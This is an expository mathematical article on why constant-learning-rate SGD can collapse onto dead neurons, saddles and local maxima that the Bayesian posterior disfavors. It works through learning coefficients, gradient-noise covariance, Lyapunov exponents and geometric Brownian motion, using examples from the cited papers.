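# When SGD Noise Favors Parameters That Bayesian Free Energy Disfavors

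## What Bayesian free energy favors and what SGD noise does

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. It starts from random parameters and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the error on a random batch of training examples. Bayesian inference instead gives every setting of the parameters a probability, the posterior, which is highest where the parameters explain the data best. SGD and the posterior disagree completely in some small models, where SGD with a constant learning rate can settle at a point from which the loss could still fall, although a posterior with enough data gives that point almost no weight. These models are counterexamples to one line of deep learning theory, which assumes that the networks the posterior favors are roughly the ones SGD will find.

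### A neuron that SGD switches off

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, built such a case from a network with one hidden neuron. The network has two weights and computes f(x) = w₂(w₁x)². There is only one input, x = 1, and its target y is −1 or 2 with equal probability. Writing u = w₂w₁² for the network's output, the average squared error is

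L = ½(u + 1)² + ½(u − 2)² = u² − u + 2.5.

The best output is the mean of the two targets, u = ½, which gives a loss of 2.25. A curve of weight pairs produces this output. A neuron with w₁ = 0 outputs zero and has a loss of 2.5. If w₂ is positive, any small nonzero w₁ lowers the loss, so this point is not a minimum.

Ziyin and colleagues started w₁ at random between −1 and 1 and w₂ between 0 and 1, which put the network fairly close to the good solutions. With a learning rate of 0.001, SGD brought the weights to the curve of global minima. With a learning rate of 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at w₁ = w₂ = 0, and the loss stayed at 2.5. The same happened over a wide range of large learning rates, up to about 0.11, where training diverged.

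The gradient on a single example with target y is 2(u − y) times the vector (2w₁w₂, w₁²). At the dead neuron, w₁ = 0 and both entries are zero whatever y is, so no example can move the weights. The line w₁ = 0 is therefore an invariant set, meaning that SGD cannot leave it once inside. On the curve of global minima, the gradient is zero only on average. An example with target −1 pushes the weights one way, and an example with target 2 pushes them equally hard the other way. Because SGD uses one example at a time, its updates are noisy at the global minima but not at the dead neuron.

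### Gradient noise

Suppose there are n training examples with losses ℓ₁(w), …, ℓₙ(w), and let L(w) be their average. At each step SGD draws a random batch of B examples and updates the parameters by

w ← w − (η/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w),

where the sum runs over the batch and η is the learning rate. The gradient noise is the difference between the batch's average gradient and the full gradient ∇L(w). Its mean is zero. If the batch is a sample with replacement, its covariance is C(w)/B, where

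C(w) = (1/n) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w)∇ℓᵢ(w)ᵀ − ∇L(w)∇L(w)ᵀ

and the sum now runs over all the data. The diagonal of this matrix holds the variance of the noise in each parameter, and the other entries tell how the noise in different parameters moves together.

C depends on w and can be zero in some or all directions. For the single neuron, C = 9ggᵀ with g = (2w₁w₂, w₁²), so the noise at any given point acts along only one direction. On the curve of global minima, g equals (1/w₁, w₁²), which is never zero. At w₁ = 0, g is zero.

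One step moves the parameters by an average amount proportional to η and adds a random part with covariance η²C(w)/B. Over 1/η steps the average motion adds up to something of order one, and the random part to a covariance of order η/B. The ratio of learning rate to batch size thus sets the strength of the noise. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, follow a common practice and replace the discrete steps with a stochastic differential equation,

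dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(η/B) C(w)^½ dW,

in which dW is the increment of a Brownian motion and one unit of time stands for 1/η steps. This is an approximation. It matches the mean and covariance of SGD's steps, but as Chen and colleagues point out, it is not the limit of SGD in continuous time (if η really went to zero, the noise term would go with it). The approximation also misses some behavior at large learning rates. In a one-parameter model, Ziyin and colleagues found a range of learning rates at which SGD's steps overshoot so badly that it leaves even a minimum, and the continuous version of the model has no such range.

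### The posterior, free energy and the learning coefficient

To compare SGD with Bayesian inference, let each ℓᵢ(w) be minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to example i. The usual cross-entropy loss has this form, and so does squared error, up to a constant, if the model assumes Gaussian errors of variance ½. With a prior density φ(w), the posterior density is proportional to φ(w)e^(−nL(w)). Because n multiplies the loss in the exponent, even a small difference in loss becomes decisive with enough data.

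A single point has posterior probability zero, so the comparison has to be between regions. The free energy of a region U is

F(U) = −log ∫ φ(w)e^(−nL(w)) dw,

with the integral taken over U. A lower free energy means more posterior weight, and the difference between two regions' free energies is the logarithm of the posterior odds.

Two things decide how much weight a region gets: the lowest loss in it, and how much room there is at nearly that loss. The second needs a definition. Take a local minimum w* and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt a theorem of the statistician Sumio Watanabe to show that, as ε goes to zero,

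V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and the positive integer m is the multiplicity. The loss in this definition is the average over the whole data distribution, since the training loss, as Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, explain, varies with the examples that happen to be in the sample.

The table shows how the two numbers vary across some simple losses, each with a minimum at zero. The last column gives the share of the interval [−1, 1], or of the square [−1, 1]², on which the loss is below 0.0001.

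| Loss | Volume with loss below ε | λ | m | Share at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^½ | 1/2 | 1 | 1% |
| w⁴ | 2ε^¼ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.008% |
| w₁²w₂² | 2ε^½ log(1/ε) + 4ε^½ | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% |

The loss w⁴ is degenerate, meaning flat to second order in at least one direction, and it has far more near-optimal parameters than w². A lower λ generally means a more degenerate minimum. A minimum with positive curvature in all d directions has λ = d/2. The loss w₁²w₂² has two parameters but λ = 1/2 rather than 1, because it is zero along both axes. Near a point on either axis away from the origin, the loss behaves like a multiple of w², with λ = 1/2 and m = 1. At the origin, λ is still 1/2 but m rises to 2, which adds a logarithmic factor that makes the volume of near-optimal parameters somewhat larger.

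The learning coefficient λ of any product of even powers, w₁^(2k₁) ⋯ w_d^(2k_d), is the smallest of the numbers 1/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of parameters that attain this minimum. Calculating λ for other losses requires a change of variables that turns them into such products, with a correction for how the change stretches volume. This is why mathematicians know λ exactly only for fairly simple models.

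The link from volume to free energy is short. Near w*, the factor e^(−n(L(w) − L(w*))) is close to one where the excess loss is well below 1/n, and negligible where it is much larger. The integral is therefore roughly e^(−nL(w*)) times V(1/n). Putting ε = 1/n into the volume law and taking minus the logarithm gives

F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

with an error that stays bounded as n grows. Watanabe proved this expansion under technical conditions, chiefly that the loss is real-analytic and that the variance of the log-likelihood ratio is not too large compared with its mean. In the precise statement the first term uses the training loss at w*. For an ordinary bowl the second term is (d/2) log n, the classical penalty for having d parameters.

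The coefficient also affects prediction. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that when the model can represent the true distribution, the expected error of Bayesian prediction on new data is λ/n to leading order. The theorem covers only Bayesian learning, but if SGD also ended up where λ is low, this might help explain why large networks predict well on data they have not seen.

### How loss trades against degeneracy

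Suppose region A is simpler than region B but fits slightly worse: its loss is higher by 0.01, its learning coefficient is lower by 1, and both multiplicities are 1. In the form that Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give for the posterior odds, the logarithm of the odds in favor of A is then

log n − 0.01n,

apart from a bounded term. With 300 examples this is about 2.7, or odds of 15 to 1 for the simpler region. The two terms balance at n ≈ 650. With 1,000 examples the odds are about 22 to 1 against A, and with 10,000 they are hopeless. The neglected term matters at sample sizes like these, and a shift of one unit either way would move the crossing point to about 530 or 760. No fixed shift changes the outcome for large n, because n grows faster than log n.

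Free energy therefore disfavors a region if it has a higher loss than some alternative and n is large enough for the difference to matter, or if it has an equal loss and a higher λ. If λ is equal too, free energy mildly disfavors the region with the lower m. The odds in favor of m = 2 over m = 1 grow only like log n, which is about 14 at a million examples.

The single neuron falls under the first case. Where w₁ = 0 and w₂ is negative, the dead neuron is a local minimum. The loss nearby is close to 2.5 + |w₂|w₁², so λ = 1/2. Near the curve of global minima, the loss is 2.25 + (u − ½)², and u changes at a nonzero rate across the curve, so λ is again 1/2. The log n terms therefore cancel, leaving a loss gap of 0.25. This makes the odds against the dead neuron roughly e^(n/4), or about 70 billion to one with 100 examples.

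### Why saddles and maxima have no learning coefficient

However, SGD ended at the origin, not on that part of the line. The origin is not a local minimum, so the calculation does not work there. Near the origin the loss is about 2.5 − w₁²w₂, which is below 2.5 wherever w₂ is positive and w₁ is not zero. These points all have a loss less than 2.5 + ε, however small ε is, so V(ε) does not shrink to zero and there is no exponent to read off. The simplest example is the maximum of −w², where every other nearby point has a lower loss.

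Levine mentions a possible substitute, which is to measure the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the critical point's loss, above or below. This gives a number at a saddle, but it gives 1/2 for both the minimum of w² and the maximum of −w², so it can't show which has more posterior weight. Estimates of λ from a trained network need the same care, because the estimator of Lau and colleagues returns a value at any parameter, whether or not it is a saddle.

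A region around a saddle has a free energy, but its posterior weight comes from points other than the saddle. In a ball of radius ½ around the origin, the single neuron's loss reaches its lowest value, 2.454, at the edge, and for large n nearly all of the ball's posterior weight lies near the edge points with that loss. A ball of radius 1.1 reaches the curve of global minima and can have a large posterior weight, but none of that weight comes from the dead neuron. Unlike a minimum, a saddle or maximum has points with lower loss arbitrarily close to it, and with enough data the posterior moves to them.

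### Langevin noise and SGD noise

There is a noisy version of gradient descent that does follow the posterior. Langevin dynamics adds noise of the same size everywhere and in every direction:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2T) dW.

Its long-run density is proportional to e^(−L(w)/T), provided this function has a finite integral. With a flat prior and temperature T = 1/n, this density is exactly the posterior, and other temperatures give flatter or more peaked versions of it. Researchers who estimate λ in large networks use a discrete form that takes batch gradients and adds Gaussian noise at each step.

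This kind of noise does draw parameters toward degenerate minimizers. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) describes how, at a small learning rate, the dynamics drift along the set of minimizers from less degenerate parts to more degenerate ones, with a pull that grows without limit near them. Getting there can take a long time. For minima separated by a barrier, *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) distinguishes the long-run probability of each minimum, which is determined by the geometry around it, from the time needed to cross between minima, which depends on the barrier.

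SGD's noise has neither uniform size nor uniform direction, and with one parameter it is easy to see what difference this makes. Ziyin and colleagues derive the long-run density of the stochastic differential equation, when one exists, as

P(w) ∝ (1/C(w)) exp(−(2B/η) ∫ L′(w)/C(w) dw).

If C is constant, this reduces to the Langevin density with T = ηC/(2B), and a parameter's density depends only on how low its loss is. If C varies, the density gains a factor 1/C(w), which is large where the noise is small, and the exponential no longer contains the original loss. The factor is infinite where C falls to zero, but whether the density concentrates there depends on how the slope of the loss compares with the noise nearby. The learning coefficient does not appear in the formula, which involves only the slope of the loss, the noise, and the ratio of η to B.

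Ziyin and colleagues also added constant noise to SGD's own noise in a model whose loss has a local maximum between two minima. The added noise kept the density finite everywhere, so the parameter could no longer settle permanently at the local maximum. It did not move the density's peak, which could still be at that maximum. The parameter therefore collapses to a single point only if the noise vanishes completely there, but SGD can have a milder bias toward regions with less noise even if it doesn't.

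### Three views

The literature offers three readings of cases like the dead neuron. Chen and colleagues develop the first, that gradient noise draws SGD toward places where the noise vanishes, even where the loss is higher. The second is that SGD broadly follows the posterior toward degenerate regions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue in *Almost Bayesian* that, under reasonable settings, SGD's local long-run distribution is a tempered posterior, adjusted for which regions SGD can reach. Wang and Murfet rely on a correspondence of this kind to steer training, but they call it a hypothesis rather than a theorem. The third reading is that noise only delays learning, so SGD may linger near a bad point but eventually leaves it, as older theorems establish for learning rates that shrink to zero.

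## The view that SGD goes where gradient noise vanishes: collapse onto a local maximum

The strongest support for the view that SGD goes where its noise vanishes comes from models with a single parameter, where we can calculate exactly what SGD does. In some of these models, SGD converges to a maximum of the loss from any starting point. Ziyin and colleagues presented their examples as failures of SGD. Chen and colleagues gave a general explanation of the effect, named it stochastic collapse, and argue that it can help networks generalize.

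### Invariant sets and stochastic attraction

Chen and colleagues call a set invariant if SGD, once inside it, stays there whatever the learning rate, the batch size and the batches. The whole parameter space is trivially invariant. A single point is invariant exactly when every example's gradient is zero there, as it is wherever the model fits every example perfectly. This condition is stricter than the one for an ordinary critical point, where only the average gradient has to be zero. A maximum of the average loss can also meet the stricter condition.

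Invariance only concerns runs that start inside the set, and a random initialization almost never does, so in practice the behavior of runs that start nearby matters more. Chen and colleagues call an invariant set stochastically attractive if, for every distance ε > 0 and every probability ρ > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that a run starting within δ of the set has a probability of at most ρ of ever getting as far as ε from it. This is a strong condition because it covers the whole infinite run. If the noise had a constant size, a local maximum could not meet this condition, because the noise would eventually push any run away from the maximum, however close it started.

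### A maximum that attracts SGD

The simplest example from Ziyin and colleagues has one parameter w and the sampled loss xw²/2. At each step SGD draws x, which is 1 or −1 + a with equal probability. The average of x is a/2, so the average loss is aw²/4. If a is negative, the sampled loss is a bowl when x = 1 and a slightly steeper hill when x = −1 + a. The average loss then has its maximum at w = 0, so gradient descent on it moves away from zero.

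For a given x the gradient is xw, which is zero at w = 0 for both values of x. The point w = 0 is thus an invariant set. Everywhere else, a step of SGD multiplies w by a random factor:

w ← (1 − ηx)w.

With a = −0.1 and η = 0.5, a step halves w when x = 1 and multiplies it by 1.55 when x = −1.1. The two factors average 1.025, so the mean of w grows by 2.5% a step, exactly as under gradient descent. Their squares average 1.326, so the mean of w² grows even faster, and by both measures SGD escapes from the maximum.

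In a typical run, w does the opposite and shrinks toward the maximum. The two values of x appear about equally often, and one step of each kind, in either order, multiplies w by 0.5 × 1.55 = 0.775. The average logarithm of the factors is ½ log 0.775 ≈ −0.127, so |w| shrinks by about 12% a step. After t steps, log|w_t/w₀| is a sum of t independent terms with this average. By the law of large numbers, log|w_t| falls by about 0.127 per step in the long run, and w converges to the maximum with probability one.

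The same calculation gives the full range of learning rates at which this happens. Typical runs shrink if the product of the two factors, (1 − η)(1 + 1.1η), lies between −1 and 1. Multiplied out, the product is 1 + 0.1η − 1.1η². This is below 1 when η > 1/11, or about 0.091. It is above −1 as long as 1.1η² − 0.1η − 2 < 0, which holds up to η ≈ 1.39. SGD thus converges to the maximum for

0.091 < η < 1.39.

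For any negative a, the range runs from a/(a − 1) to (a − √(a² − 8a + 8))/(2(a − 1)).

At learning rates below this range, SGD does escape the maximum, but slowly. Escape is fastest at a learning rate of about 0.045, where the typical distance from the maximum grows by only 0.11% a step and takes about 2,000 steps to grow tenfold. This is half the growth rate of gradient descent with the same learning rate. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, among learning rates up to 1, the fastest escape rate goes to zero as a does, so none of these learning rates gets SGD away from the maximum quickly if the hill is only slightly steeper than the bowl.

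Ziyin and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs with a = −1 and η = 0.8, where the factors are 0.2 and 2.6, and the runs gathered at the maximum as predicted. They then added w⁴/4 to the loss, which creates two minima at about ±0.71. Many runs started close to one of these minima, but none of them converged there, and the runs again gathered at the maximum. The effect also occurs with AMSGrad and Adam, popular variants of SGD that rescale each step by the size of recent gradients. With a = −0.1 and a learning rate of 0.2, AMSGrad converged to the maximum with or without momentum (a running average of past gradients), while Adam did so only without it.

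### Why averages mislead

The gap between the mean and the typical run is easiest to see at η = 1. Drawing x = 1 then sets w to exactly zero, where it stays, and drawing x = −1.1 multiplies w by 2.1. After 20 steps, the chance that w is still nonzero is about one in a million. But the mean of w has grown by a factor of 2.65, because in a run where w is still nonzero, it is 2.8 million times its initial value.

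At η = 0.5 no single step sets w to zero, but after 100 steps a typical w is still only about three millionths of its starting value. The mean is 12 times the starting value, and the root mean square is more than a million times it. The mean comes mostly from runs in which x = −1.1 turned up about 76 times out of 100. Only about one run in 11 million has that many, so a simulation of 2,000 runs would almost certainly contain none. The mean over all possible runs is therefore a poor guide to what someone will see when they train a network once or a few times.

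This problem affects maxima and saddles generally. Close to a critical point where the noise vanishes, SGD's steps are approximately linear in the distance from the point, so the mean of the parameters follows gradient descent and moves away. The average distance of the parameters from the point is at least as large as the distance of their mean from it. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use this to prove that in the linear approximation the average distance does not go to zero from almost every starting point, at any learning rate. The same is true of the average of any higher power of the distance. They call a critical point a Type-II saddle if it is not a minimum and the gradient noise vanishes there along the escape directions. Anyone who judges stability by the mean or the variance will conclude that SGD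 always escapes from such a point.

The same difficulty appears in recent work on larger models. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, derive equations for the mean and covariance of the parameters across many SGD runs. In small linear networks and a small classifier of handwritten digits, the equations worked well at low and moderate noise. At higher noise they failed, as rare runs far from the rest came to dominate the variance. Schmid and Murray also note that the variance diverges and typical runs become unstable at different curvatures, so at a sharp minimum the variance can diverge while typical runs stay bounded.

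### The Lyapunov exponent

The quantity that decides the fate of typical runs is the average logarithm of the growth factor. Suppose that every example's gradient vanishes at a point w*, and let h be the second derivative of the loss on a random batch at that point. Near w*, a step multiplies the distance to w* by about |1 − ηh|. The Lyapunov exponent is E log|1 − ηh|, the long-run growth rate of the logarithm of the distance. In the linear approximation, as Ziyin and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper, the parameter converges in probability to w* if and only if

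E log|1 − ηh| < 0.

For small steps, log|1 − ηh| is approximately −ηh − η²h²/2. The condition then becomes

η > −2E[h]/E[h²].

At a maximum, E[h] is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and the learning rate has to exceed it. The numerator measures how strongly the average loss pushes the parameter away from the maximum, and the denominator is mostly the variation in curvature between batches. The formula gives a threshold of 0.0905 for a = −0.1, where the exact value is 0.0909, and 0.4 for a = −1, where the exact value is 0.5. Larger batches raise the threshold because they reduce the variation in h without changing its average. For a = −0.1 and batches of eight, the threshold is about 0.7.

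A negative exponent means that typical runs converge to the maximum. Stochastic attraction also requires them to stay close to it on the way, which can be shown using a fractional power of the distance. For a = −0.1 and η = 0.5, the two kinds of step multiply |w|^0.8 by 0.574 and 1.420. These factors average to 0.997, so the expected value of |w|^0.8 falls at every step. By Doob's maximal inequality, a nonnegative quantity with this property has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. The chance that a run starting at w₀ ever gets as far as ε from the maximum is therefore at most (|w₀|/ε)^0.8, which is 0.4% when |w₀| is a thousandth of ε.

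A suitable power p exists whenever the exponent is negative, because for small p the average of |1 − ηh|^p is approximately 1 + p E log|1 − ηh|. The argument also works when the loss is not exactly quadratic and the data set is finite, because close enough to the point, the corrections to the growth factors are too small to raise the average above 1. Chen and colleagues use the same technique to prove their theorems on attraction in continuous time.

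With many parameters, the growth factors become random matrices, and the linear approximation is harder to remove. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) presents a theorem that removes it for global minima. If a global minimum meets a regularity condition, as generic ones do, it is locally stable under the full nonlinear dynamics when its Lyapunov exponent is negative and unstable when the exponent is positive. This supports using the exponent as a stability criterion, although the theorem does not cover maxima or saddles.

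### The same condition in continuous time

Chen and colleagues reach an equivalent condition through the stochastic differential equation that approximates SGD. Near a maximum at zero whose noise vanishes there, the average slope is roughly proportional to θ, and so is the size of the noise. The equation is then approximately geometric Brownian motion,

dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dW,

which is also a standard model of stock prices. Here μ is the rate at which the average loss pushes θ away from zero, and ζ sets the strength of the noise.

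Suppose that θ is positive. To find out how a typical run behaves, one again takes logarithms. A small relative change r in θ changes log θ by log(1 + r) ≈ r − r²/2. In ordinary calculus the squared term disappears as the time step shrinks. It does not disappear here, because the noise over a short time dt has variance ζ² dt, which is of the same order as the drift. What remains is the Itô term, −ζ²/2:

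d(log θ) = (μ − ζ²/2) dt + ζ dW.

The extra term arises because equal percentage gains and losses do not cancel. A quantity that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends up 1% lower. The mean of θ still grows like e^(μt), but typical runs shrink to zero if μ < ζ²/2.

To apply this to other losses, let D(θ) = ηC(θ)/(2B), where C is the variance of the gradient for a single example. Matching terms gives μ = −L″(0) and ζ² = D″(0). Chen and colleagues prove that if the loss and the noise are smooth enough and D″(0) > 0, the point is stochastically attractive when

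L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0,

and not attractive when the sum is negative. If the sum is exactly zero, higher derivatives decide. At a minimum L″(0) is positive, and the condition always holds. At a maximum L″(0) is negative, and the noise has to make up the difference. Because D is proportional to η/B, a higher learning rate or a smaller batch allows SGD to collapse onto a steeper maximum.

In the two-outcome model with a = −0.1, L″(0) is −0.05 and C(w) = 1.1025w². The theorem gives a threshold of η ≈ 0.0907, between the small-step estimate and the exact value. It does not give the upper limit of 1.39, because the continuous equation has no discrete steps that can overshoot.

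### Collapse in a double well

A loss with two minima allows a direct comparison with the posterior. Chen and colleagues use L(θ) = (θ² − μ)²/4, which has minima at ±√μ and a local maximum at zero. With noise of size ζθ, the equation is

dθ = (μθ − θ³) dt + ζθ dW.

This is the continuous version of the quartic loss that Ziyin and colleagues simulated, for which μ = −a/2.

The Fokker–Planck equation describes how the probability density p of θ changes over time:

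∂p/∂t = −∂/∂θ[(μθ − θ³)p] + ½ ∂²/∂θ²[ζ²θ²p].

In the long run the density stops changing, and the net flow of probability past any point is zero. This gives

(μθ − θ³)p = ½ d/dθ(ζ²θ²p).

Write q = θ²p and consider positive θ. Dividing both sides by ζ²q/2 gives

q′/q = (2μ/ζ²)(1/θ) − 2θ/ζ².

Integrating this and dividing by θ² gives the stationary density,

p(θ) ∝ θ^(2μ/ζ² − 2) exp(−θ²/ζ²),

with the same shape on the negative side.

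The exponent of θ determines how the density behaves at the maximum, θ = 0. If the exponent is positive, the density is zero there. If it is between −1 and 0, the density is infinite there, but the area under it is finite. If it is −1 or less, the area is infinite, so no stationary density exists away from zero and all the probability ends up at the maximum. For μ = 1, the exponent reaches 0 at ζ² = 1 and −1 at ζ² = 2. The table gives the long-run share of time that θ spends within 0.01 of the maximum.

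| ζ² | Power of θ | Long-run density at the maximum | Time within 0.01 of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Zero, with peaks at ±0.71 | 0.0002% |
| 1.5 | −0.67 | Infinite, with finite area | 22% |
| 1.9 | −0.95 | Infinite, with finite area | 78% |
| 2.5 | −1.2 | All probability at the maximum | 100% |

Even weak noise shifts the density toward the maximum. For ζ² below 1, the density peaks at ±√(1 − ζ²) rather than at the minima, ±1. *Absorption properties of stochastic equations with Hölder diffusion coefficients* (2012) gives the same three regimes for this equation.

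When ζ² is between 1 and 2, θ spends much of its time very close to the maximum but always leaves. The logarithm of a small θ grows at an average rate of 1 − ζ²/2, which is still positive, so the maximum is not attractive even though the density is infinite there. When ζ² is above 2, this rate is negative. Farther out, the θ³ term pulls θ inward and makes the rate even more negative, so runs converge to the maximum wherever they start. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the share of runs near zero rose abruptly at the predicted value, ζ² = 2μ.

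Two published formulas make this distinction unclear. The potential Chen and colleagues give for the stationary density has the wrong coefficient on its logarithm and does not reproduce their threshold, which is correct. In their continuous-time analysis, Ziyin and colleagues place the collapse at the noise level where the density first becomes infinite, but the area under the density is still finite there, and full collapse requires twice as much noise.

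The posterior behaves very differently. The loss is μ²/4 at the maximum and zero at the minima, so with a flat prior the ratio of the posterior density at the maximum to that at either minimum is

exp(−nμ²/4).

For μ = 1 the gap in loss is 0.25, the same as for the dead neuron, so the posterior disfavors the maximum about as strongly. SGD with ζ² = 1.5 spends roughly 60 times as long within 0.01 of the maximum as within 0.01 of the nearest minimum, and with ζ² above 2 it ends at the maximum. More data makes the posterior favor the minima more strongly but has no such effect on SGD, whose density depends on η/B and on how much the examples differ, but not on their number. Under a flat prior, the posterior does not favor the maximum at any sample size, although a prior concentrated there could make it do so.

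### Limits of the mechanism

For SGD to collapse onto the maximum, the noise has to vanish there, but not too quickly. If the noise near zero has size ζ|θ|^q instead of ζ|θ|, the Itô term is −½ζ²|θ|^(2q−2). When q is greater than 1, this term vanishes as θ approaches zero but the outward push μ does not, so the maximum repels nearby runs however large ζ is. *Absorption properties* identifies noise proportional to the distance as the borderline case in this family. For SGD, the examples therefore have to differ in their curvature at the maximum. If they all had the same negative curvature there, the noise would vanish too quickly, and SGD would leave much as gradient descent does.

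Collapse onto a maximum requires a learning rate η that is neither too small nor too large. When η is small, the slope of the loss dominates, because it contributes an amount of order η to each step's average logarithm, while the noise contributes only order η². *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025) studies SGD with zero-mean random noise at each step, in the limit where the step size goes to zero. In that limit, a run that starts near a maximum can stay there for a number of steps that depends on how many derivatives of the loss vanish, but it can still reach a local minimum given enough steps. Older theorems on escape from saddles also assume shrinking steps or noise that does not vanish, so the examples of collapse do not contradict them.

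Reducing the learning rate after a collapse may not help much. In the two-outcome model with a = −0.1, 1,000 steps at η = 0.5 typically shrink w by a factor of e^127. Undoing this would take more than 110,000 steps, even at the learning rate below the trapping range that gives the fastest escape. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would already have rounded w to exactly zero, after which no learning rate could move it.

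SGD collapses onto steep maxima over a much narrower range of learning rates. With a = −10, that range is only 0.91 to 1.08, around the learning rate at which drawing x = 1 sends w to zero in one step. The range is wide at a = −0.1 because the curvatures of the bowl and the hill, 1 and −1.1, nearly cancel, with an average of only −0.05.

Ziyin and colleagues chose their losses and data to make SGD fail, and describe the results as toy examples far from practice. The calculations prove that collapse onto a maximum is possible, but not that it is common. For it to happen in a real network, every example's gradient would have to vanish at the same place, as it can when the network's symmetries allow neurons to switch off or become identical.

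## The same view in small networks: dead neurons, lost signals and saddles

Neural networks have many regions of parameter space that SGD cannot leave, and most of them come from the network's architecture rather than the data. In the two most common kinds, a neuron's weights are all zero or two neurons are identical. Gradient noise can draw SGD to either kind, even when moving away would lower the loss.

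### Neurons that SGD cannot revive or separate

Take one hidden neuron. It multiplies its inputs h by incoming weights w, adds a bias b and applies an activation function σ. Its outgoing weights v carry the result to the next layer. Let g be the gradient of one example's loss with respect to the sums that the next layer receives. By the chain rule,

∂ℓ/∂v = σ(w·h + b) g,

∂ℓ/∂w = (g·v) σ′(w·h + b) h,

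∂ℓ/∂b = (g·v) σ′(w·h + b).

Now suppose that w, b and v are all zero. The gradient for v is zero if σ(0) = 0, which is true of tanh, ReLU and most other activation functions in use. The gradients for w and b are zero because they contain v. This holds for every example, so no batch can change these parameters, and the network behaves exactly like a smaller one without the neuron. Chen and colleagues call the set of parameters where w, b and v are all zero a sign invariant set.

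In general, a neuron stays dead only if its incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, since nonzero weights on either side can move the others away from zero. The dead neuron with output w₂(w₁x)² needed only w₁ = 0, because the square function also has zero slope at zero. ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, allows another kind of dead neuron. If w·h + b is negative for every example, then σ and σ′ are both zero and the neuron's weights can have any size. In the first hidden layer such a neuron never recovers, because its inputs, the data, do not change. In a deeper layer, changes in earlier layers can revive it, unless the whole layer is inactive. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) proves that if a layer is inactive, the gradient of every parameter up to that layer stays exactly zero throughout training.

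Two neurons in the same layer with equal incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights have equal gradients, so they take the same steps and stay identical. Together they are equivalent to a single neuron. Chen and colleagues call the set of parameters where two neurons match in this way a permutation invariant set. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has 100 sign invariant sets and 4,950 permutation invariant sets, one for each pair of neurons.

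### Reflection symmetry

Both kinds of set come from symmetries of the network. If the activation function is odd, like tanh, flipping the signs of a neuron's parameters w, b and v leaves the output unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. Swapping two neurons in a layer also leaves the output unchanged. Each operation is a reflection R of parameter space, and its mirror is the set of parameters that R leaves in place. For the sign flip, the mirror is the set where w, b and v are all zero, and for the swap, it is the set where the two neurons are identical.

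Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proves that the mirror of any such reflection is an invariant set. Suppose that ℓ(Rθ) = ℓ(θ) for every θ. Differentiating both sides gives

∇ℓ(θ) = R∇ℓ(Rθ).

On the mirror Rθ = θ, so the gradient equals its own reflection and has no component leading out of the mirror. This is true for every example, so SGD stays on the mirror. Chen and colleagues prove that the symmetry can be approximate, as long as the difference between ℓ(Rθ) and ℓ(θ) shrinks faster than the distance to the mirror. Their result also covers smooth activation functions that pass through zero but are not odd, such as GELU.

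The symmetry also determines how fast the gradient noise vanishes near the mirror. Let r be the distance from the mirror along some direction. Since the loss is the same on both sides, its expansion in r has no odd terms and starts with ½hr², where the curvature h can differ between examples. An example's gradient across the mirror is then approximately hr, so the noise is proportional to distance, as collapse required in one dimension. The mirror can therefore attract SGD if the average loss does not push outward too strongly.

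### When label noise switches off a neuron

Chen and colleagues calculate this balance for a single neuron with one input, f(x) = w₂σ(w₁x). They train it by gradient descent with label noise, adding a fresh random error of size ζ to every target at each step. They scale the noise so that it does not average out over a large data set. The origin, where both weights are zero, is stochastically attractive if

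σ′(0)ηζ²/2 > |Σxy| / Σx².

The right-hand side is the size of the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin, and measures how much signal the data contain.

To see where the condition comes from, take σ′(0) = 1, scale the inputs so that the average of x² is 1, and write s for the average of xy. Close to the origin the neuron is approximately linear, and its weights follow

dw₁ = s w₂ dt + √η ζ w₂ dW,

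dw₂ = s w₁ dt + √η ζ w₁ dW.

Each weight moves in proportion to the other, and the same noise enters both equations. Adding and subtracting them gives two separate equations:

d(w₁ + w₂) = s(w₁ + w₂) dt + √η ζ (w₁ + w₂) dW,

d(w₁ − w₂) = −s(w₁ − w₂) dt − √η ζ (w₁ − w₂) dW.

Both describe geometric Brownian motion. The logarithm of the sum's size drifts at the rate s − ηζ²/2, and the logarithm of the difference's size drifts at the rate −s − ηζ²/2. Without noise, a positive s makes the sum grow and the difference shrink, so the origin is a saddle. With noise, both shrink if ηζ²/2 is larger than |s|, which is the condition in the theorem.

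For a signal of 0.05 and label noise ζ = 1, the threshold learning rate is η = 0.1. At η = 0.05, the sum of the weights typically grows tenfold in about 1,800 steps and the neuron learns the signal. At η = 0.15, the sum typically shrinks tenfold in about 600 steps. Halving the label noise raises the threshold to 0.4, because the threshold is inversely proportional to ζ².

In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the share of runs that ended within 0.01 of the origin rose abruptly at the predicted noise level, which confirms the local prediction. But the weights started very close to the origin, typically about 0.001 away, so the simulations do not show how often a neuron with ordinary starting weights would collapse.

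### Weak signals in a linear network

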